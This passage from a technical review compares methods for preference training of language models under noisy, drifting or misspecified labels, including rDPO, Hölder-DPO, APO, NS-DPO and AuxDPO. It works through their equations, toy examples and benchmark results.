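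The second test used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue data without added noise, so the true flip rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues tried flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on part of the test set. They then had a judge model compare the trained policy's answers with the ones annotators had chosen, and measured how much the policy's win rate improved on the starting model's. With Llama-2-7b as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, the improvement was 51.20% for rDPO, 45.78% for DPO and 39.16% for cDPO. With gpt2-large and a Llama judge, it was 24.32%, 22.20% and 18.34%, respectively.

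This is better evidence about real annotators, though the advantage over DPO is much smaller than on IMDb. The comparison also favours rDPO somewhat, since cDPO had to use the value of q that suited rDPO. These figures have no error bars.

Outsiders can easily repeat such tests because TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, includes rDPO. A user sets the loss type to "robust" and enters the flip rate as the label-smoothing value. Zhou and colleagues used this version to train gpt2-large on 1,697 synthetic pairs about financial decisions, with the low-risk answer treated as preferred. At a flip rate of 47.5%, the win rate against the starting model was 59.0% for rDPO and 55.4% for DPO. At 38%, the rates were 65.8% and 60.4%. Across five runs, however, rDPO's results had a standard deviation of about five points, as large as its lead over DPO.

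Oddly, they also found that rDPO did better than DPO when they deliberately flipped about 27% of the labels. They compare this to label smoothing, in which softened labels keep a classifier from becoming overconfident. If they are right, some of rDPO's advantage may have little to do with undoing noise.

### When the loss has no minimum

As with the private reward model, only the assumed bounds on the parameters stop the rDPO loss from falling without limit. At q = 0.4, the loss for a margin x is −log σ(x) − 2x, which is about −20 at a margin of 10. Averaged over all possible label flips, the loss equals the clean DPO loss, so it is never negative. But a real dataset usually contains each comparison once, with one label. A network large enough to fit every label separately can lower its training loss without limit by raising every recorded margin, on wrong labels as well as right ones. In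 practice, the learning rate and the length of training have to limit the margins. The IMDb runs lasted only 1.6 passes through the data, which probably left little time to memorize the labels.

A wrong value of q can cause the same trouble even with unlimited data. If the recorded labels favour a response with frequency f, rDPO settles where

σ(x) = (f − q)/(1 − 2q).

Suppose half the comparisons are easy and annotators never err on them, while on the other half they err 40% of the time, so the average flip rate is 0.2. If 90% of annotators prefer A in an easy pair, the formula gives 1.17, which is not a probability, and the margin grows without limit. For a hard pair with the same true preference, the recorded frequency is 58% and the formula gives 0.63 instead of 0.9. The model still ranks the responses correctly, but it becomes overconfident on easy comparisons and remains underconfident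 on hard ones.

*SquareχPO* criticizes the logarithmic loss for having no upper limit, which lets a single corrupted label add an enormous amount to the total. The squared error of a probability, by contrast, never exceeds 1.

### Flip rates that depend on the example

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, reject the single flip rate as unfounded, since mistakes surely depend on what the annotator is reading. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), estimates a separate rate for each pair of responses, using a small logistic regression on their lengths, how improbable they are under the model, and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between this regression and the policy.

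With qᵢ as the estimated rate for a pair, the FA-DPO loss is

−log[(1 − qᵢ)σ(x) + qᵢσ(−x)].

This loss is the maximum likelihood loss for a model that includes the label flips. In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues considered the version with one fixed flip rate and called it biased, because its average value differs from the clean loss. But Xu and colleagues prove that both losses reach their minimum at the same point if the flip rates are correct, and only that point matters for training. Weng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for private labels.

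At qᵢ = 0.4 and a margin of −3, FA-DPO's gradient weight is 0.02, compared with 2.95 for rDPO. FA-DPO's weight falls to zero at qᵢ = 0.5, and above that training treats the label as reversed. The method's weak point is its estimate of qᵢ. The proof that the regression converges assumes that the policy already predicts true preferences correctly, while the proof for the policy assumes correct flip rates. Neither proof covers the start of training, when both the policy and the flip rates are wrong.

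*RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of labels and annotators instead. Suppose an annotator is right 80% of the time, and the current model gives the recorded preference a probability of 5%. By Bayes' rule, the label is correct with probability 0.04/(0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. The method trains on the recorded label with weight 0.17 and on the opposite label with weight 0.83, then resets each annotator's reliability to the average probability that their labels are correct. This is cDPO with a separate, continually updated q for every label. It can identify careless annotators without measuring q beforehand, but it could misclassify people with unusual tastes as careless.

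### Outliers and the hardest test for rDPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, use a stricter criterion for robustness. They argue that a flipped pair's influence on the learned parameters should fall to zero as the model's estimated probability that the label is wrong approaches one. Under DPO, this influence approaches a positive constant. cDPO lowers the constant and rDPO raises it, as the gradient weights above imply.

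Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the influence by a power of σ(x). With the default power of 2, a flipped pair at a margin of −3 has an influence of 0.002, compared with 0.95 under DPO. They say that no earlier variant makes the influence of an extreme outlier vanish, including Dr. DPO, the distributionally robust method of Wu and colleagues. The claim about Dr. DPO looks doubtful, because in the formula they give for it, each pair's gradient is also multiplied by a power of σ(x), which should have the same effect.

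At the default setting, the Hölder-DPO loss for a pair is −3σ(x)² + 2σ(x)³. The losses for a label and its opposite add up to −1, so random flips shrink the average loss without moving its minimum, and the user doesn't need to know the flip rate q. However, the method cannot represent genuine disagreement among annotators. If 73% of them prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the model gives A a preference probability of 100%, whereas rDPO with the correct q would give 73%.

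Fujisawa and colleagues repeated the IMDb experiment with three passes through the data. Hölder-DPO scored 0.94 at q = 0.4 and beat all the other methods, so rDPO scored below 0.94 on a task where its inventors had reported 0.99. Longer training may have given rDPO more time to fit wrong labels, but no experiment has isolated that cause.

They also trained two larger models on OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. GPT-4 judged the results:

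| Method | Win rate, Ministral-8B | Win rate, NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |

The gap between rDPO and DPO is too small to mean much, but rDPO showed no benefit under uniform random flips at a high rate, the case Chowdhury and colleagues designed it for. Fujisawa and colleagues were promoting their own method, and they trained with compressed models and small add-on weights to save memory. This is still the strongest evidence against rDPO because it comes from the largest models in any of these comparisons.

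Hölder-DPO can also estimate the share of wrong labels. For Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, it gives about 25%, well above the 10% that worked best for rDPO. These estimates are rough. On IMDb, where 40% of the labels were wrong, they ranged from 24% to 44% depending on the power of σ(x). Removing the suspect pairs still improved every method, and ordinary DPO on the filtered data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data.

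Fujisawa and colleagues read the removed examples and found many harmful requests to which both responses gave the information instead of refusing. Reversing the label on such a pair would not make it correct, so this kind of error cannot be modeled with a flip rate.

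## Which comparisons to collect, and when DPO fails on clean data, 2024 to 2026

All the methods described so far start from a finished dataset. They allow for wrong labels but assume that the dataset contains the right comparisons, that people's preferences stay the same, and that the model can represent those preferences. From 2024, Chowdhury and coauthors examined each of these assumptions. The last one matters most, because when it is false, DPO can fail even with unlimited correct labels.

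### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers usually pick prompts at random when they collect preferences. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024), Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, with Chowdhury as last author, constructed a case where this goes wrong. There are N prompts with two responses each. The reward is a weighted sum of two features, with true weights α × (1/2, √3/2). Subtracting the second response's features from the first's gives (1, 0) on every prompt but one, and (−1/2, √3/2) on the remaining prompt. The first response's reward is therefore higher by α/2 on every prompt.

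Suppose N is 10,000, α is 18.4 and annotators label 100 random prompts. With probability at least 98%, the sample misses the odd prompt and every label is correct. The labels then provide evidence that the first feature is good but none about the second. Among weight vectors no longer than α, the best fit is (α, 0), which puts all the weight on the first feature. On the odd prompt, this fit ranks the worse response higher, and the policy loses 9.2 units of reward.

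Their algorithm, active preference optimization (APO), looks for the comparison it knows least about. For a pair whose feature vectors differ by z, the uncertainty is

√(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ σ′(estimated reward difference) zzᵀ.

The sum runs over the pairs labelled so far, σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid, and λ is a small constant. This uncertainty is the width of the confidence ellipsoid in the direction z. APO selects the pair with the highest uncertainty for labelling, updates its estimate of the weights and repeats. An optimistic bandit learner would also favour high rewards, but APO doesn't need to because labelling a poor response carries no penalty. In the example, APO selects the odd prompt by its second query, and one correct label of each kind is enough for the best fit to equal the true weights.

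With T labels, the suboptimality gap on the worst prompt is at most of order d/√(γT), ignoring logarithms and the bound on the weights. The factor 1/γ from the earlier bounds appears only under a square root. Das and colleagues believe that no method can remove the factor.

The example shows why choosing comparisons can help, but the theorem doesn't prove that APO does better than random selection there with few labels. The rewards are so large that 1/γ is about N², or 100 million, so the bound for APO becomes informative only after more than 100 million labels. By then, random selection would have covered every prompt thousands of times. The random learner's average loss is also small, below 0.001, because it fails on only one prompt in 10,000.

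In the experiments, they used a version of APO that takes less compute because it selects pairs in batches and leaves σ′ out of H. Uncertainty then depends only on the features, which come from a fixed model, so APO could have chosen all its pairs before anyone labelled one.

On the IMDb task, a reward model trained on the 5% of 5,000 pairs that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. GPT-2 trained with a reward model from APO's 10% beat GPT-2 trained with one from a random 40%, with a win rate of 60:40. APO also beat random selection 60:40 with gemma-2b on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, where each method used 2,000 pairs and another reward model was the judge.

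Both tests used random selection as the only baseline. For the dialogue test, the researchers also weighted the training set towards hard pairs, those with a reward difference between −1 and 1. These made up about 43% of the available data but 56% of the training set. The researchers acknowledge that random selection is more likely to do badly on such data.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that APO chooses which pairs to label by the width of an interval and ignores where the interval lies. Suppose the estimated reward difference is 5 ± 2 for one pair and 0.3 ± 1 for another. APO would select the first, although the sign of its difference is already settled. Zhao and Jun subtract the size of the estimate from the interval's half-width, which gives −3 and 0.7, and select the second.

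Suppose a problem has d independent directions, and the true difference is 1 in every direction except one, where it is h. To get every sign right, APO's rule needs on the order of d/h² labels, while Zhao and Jun's needs d + 1/h². With d = 100 and h = 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000 labels for APO and 200 for Zhao and Jun. Their method also classified held-out pairs from the helpful and harmless data more accurately than APO did. But Zhao and Jun want to rank every pair correctly, whereas APO is designed to keep the loss of reward small, and misranking a pair with a difference of 0.1 reduces the reward by only 0.1.

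Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, recommend labeling pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, which is nearly the opposite advice. They draw responses from 30 open models and use a language model as the annotator. Their datasets matched or beat those from fixed selection rules with as little as one-sixth of the labels, and also beat those from standard bandit rules, including one that picks the most uncertain pair, much as APO does. The goals differ again, because they evaluate models fine-tuned on the data as well as reward models. A near tie may help locate a reward model's decision boundary but give a policy little to learn from.

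In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the current policy generates the responses. Active selection gave no consistent gain in win rate over random selection and took about 20 times as long per update. It did help Gemma-2B on harmlessness, where some runs with random selection collapsed and lost much of their general ability. Their rule picks prompts with varied responses and then pairs with a large difference in implicit reward, so this isn't a direct test of APO. They suggest, plausibly, that fresh responses from a capable model are already varied enough. APO's advantage probably depends on the pool of prompts, and should be largest when a few prompts contain information that the rest lack.

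### When preferences change

A dataset collected over years can contain labels that were right when annotators made them but are wrong now. Ordinary DPO treats these labels as noise and gives them the same weight as recent ones. In *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), Son, Bankes, Chowdhury and colleagues let the hidden reward in the BTL model change over time. Their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), multiplies the loss on each pair by a discount factor c for every time step of the pair's age. With c = 0.95, a label 14 steps older than another counts about half as much, and one 50 steps older counts about 8% as much.

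The best discount depends on how much preferences drift. Let V be a limit on the total distance that the true weights move over S time steps. The theorem sets

c = 1 − √(V/(dS)),

which is 0.95 when V is 1, d is 4 and S is 100, and 0.90 when V is 4. Faster drift calls for faster forgetting. The suboptimality gap under current preferences is then at most of order d√V/n^(1/4), for n pairs spread evenly over time.

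Son and colleagues compare this rate with the n^(−1/4) rate in the 2024 analysis of rDPO. The slow rate in that analysis came from the proof, but here it seems to come from discounting. The weights add up to about 1/(1 − c) time steps' worth of data, which is proportional to √S. The effective sample size for n pairs is therefore about √n, so an error proportional to the inverse square root of the effective sample size shrinks like n^(−1/4).

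For the main experiment, they trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, spread at random over 100 time steps. One reward model labelled the pairs up to a change point at step 51, 66 or 81, and another labelled the rest. They tested against the second model's preferences. When the change came late and the two reward models disagreed on most pairs, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than the methods that ignore time. It matched DPO when the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, and when there was no change.

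These conditions can be much harsher than rDPO allows. If the models disagree on every pair and the change comes at step 81, about 80% of the training labels are wrong by current standards. No correction that assumes a flip rate below one half can recover from that without using the dates.

A second test used survey answers that shifted gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that don't account for time. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference.

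All this drift was artificial, and the language-model tests left out an obvious competitor, training only on recent data. With a well-chosen window, that approach ended up about as accurate as NS-DPO in a small synthetic test, though it took more training steps. On one dataset, the researchers also set the discount using the known change point, which a developer would have to guess.

### A reward the model cannot express

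The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can give any probability to any response. Real language models have fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so they can express only some reward functions as implicit rewards. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO does when the true reward is not among them. Even with unlimited data that follow the BTL model exactly, DPO can only choose the expressible reward that minimizes

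Σ n(a, a′) × KL(p*(a, a′), p(a, a′)).

Here n(a, a′) is the number of comparisons between responses a and a′, p* is the true probability that people prefer a, and p is the model's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are and is zero only if they are equal. DPO thus projects the true reward onto the set of rewards the model can express. If the true reward is in that set, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, fitting some pairs better means fitting others worse, and the balance depends on the counts.

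Their example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter t, and its probabilities are proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1. Training starts at t = 0, where each response has a probability of one third and the expected reward is 1. Raising t makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely.

The implicit reward of the first response exceeds that of the third by βt. The true difference is 1, so if all the data compare these two, DPO sets βt = 1. With β = 2 that means t = 0.5. The probabilities become 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, and the expected reward falls to 0.88. Every label can be drawn from the correct preference probabilities, and training still makes the policy worse than when it started. The same calculation for the other pairs gives very different results:

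| Data compare only | t | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| First and third responses | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| First and second | −0.25 | 1.09 |
| Second and third | −1.00 | 1.42 |

The failure can also occur when the data is only partly one-sided. Gopalan and colleagues obtained an expected reward of 0.895 from DPO with 50 comparisons of the first and third responses and five of each other pair. With ten comparisons of each pair, the expected reward was 1.17.

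Two-stage RLHF never lowers the expected reward in this way if its reward model has learned the true reward, which is a strong assumption. A reward model with the same single feature would make the same projection, so RLHF has this advantage only when its reward model can express rewards that the policy cannot.

### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the proposed fix, adds a variable δ for each response in the training data. The margin for a pair becomes the usual DPO margin plus the δ of the preferred response minus the δ of the other. These variables account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent, and the developer discards them after training.

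Without a constraint, the δ values could fit all the labels and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore allows only values that would not change the policy if RLHF used them as its reward. Formally, when the gradient of each response's log-probability is multiplied by that response's δ and its probability under the reference policy, the products must sum to zero.

In the three-response example, this means the first two responses must have the same δ. If that δ is 1.5, the third response's δ is 0, and βt is −0.5, the combined rewards are −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and 0. All three comparisons fit, so the counts no longer matter, and t is negative, as it should be. In the run with 50 comparisons of the first and third responses, AuxDPO reached an expected reward of 1.199.

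The proof that AuxDPO finds the RLHF solution assumes a β large enough to keep the policy close to the reference. The reported runs are consistent with β = 1, where exact RLHF would give a t of about −1 and a reward of 1.42. AuxDPO moved t in the right direction but only about half as far, to −0.5. Fine-tuning often uses a much smaller β; Son and colleagues used 0.1.

On language models the reported gains are large. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, an exam of about 12,000 questions with ten options each:

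| Method | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Before training | 25.37% |
| DPO | 27.06% |
| IPO | 31.73% |
| DPOP | 32.64% |
| AuxDPO | 39.26% |

(DPOP is a variant of DPO that discourages the model from lowering the probability of preferred responses.) When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, the lead over DPO was smaller, at 51.95% to 46.60%. A second test measured only whether a model gave the correct answer a higher score than a wrong one. On this test, IPO did better than AuxDPO in one setting. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, IPO improved accuracy by 14.58% and AuxDPO by 12.52%.

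Preferences between chat answers add a surprising 14 points on an exam, and the theory may not explain this gain. A model with 8 billion trainable parameters has far more of them than the dataset has responses, so the responses' gradients are probably linearly independent. In that case, only δ = 0 satisfies the exact constraint, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty on each batch and add a term that keeps δ away from zero. The gain may come from this looser version rather than from the mechanism in the proof.

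Their tests with fewer trainable parameters fit the theory better. AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small add-on, which limits what the model can express. It also used about 82 GB of memory on most of the eight GPUs, compared with 29 GB or less for DPO.

### What remains of the 2024 guarantee

The 2024 bound for rDPO shrinks to zero as the data grow, but in the three-response example more data only bring DPO's estimate closer to the wrong t. Both results are correct. The example has a log-linear policy and a reference policy that covers every response, as the 2024 theorem requires, but it violates the theorem's assumption that the policy can express the true reward. Chowdhury had seen a similar failure in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, where a single arm that broke the linear pattern was enough to make otherwise optimal algorithms fail.

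Removing label noise doesn't help when DPO fails on clean data. With the correct flip rate, rDPO leads to the same policy that DPO would learn from clean labels, even if that policy is worse than the reference policy.

The example breaks a second assumption of the 2024 theorem, that the responses in each pair come from the reference policy. Here that policy is uniform, so it would produce the three comparisons equally often, and with equal counts DPO improved the expected reward to 1.17. This improvement is expected because, when reward differences are small and β is large, the projection weighted by the reference policy's own sampling gives nearly the same answer as RLHF, whether or not the model can express the reward. With equal counts, DPO's t was −0.43 and AuxDPO's was −0.50. The risk is therefore greatest when the pairs come from another source, as in UltraFeedback, where other models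 wrote the responses.

Limited capacity may not be the only reason DPO and RLHF diverge. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) attributes a gap between them to reference policies that favour the worse response, and reports that DPO optimises a different objective from RLHF on nearly half the pairs in the paper's data.

Active selection also changes the counts, so with a misspecified model it can change what DPO learns as well as how quickly. In the three-response example, the first and second responses differ most in their single feature, so APO would select that comparison every time. This happens to push t in the right direction, but APO's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the guarantee also requires that the model can express the true reward.
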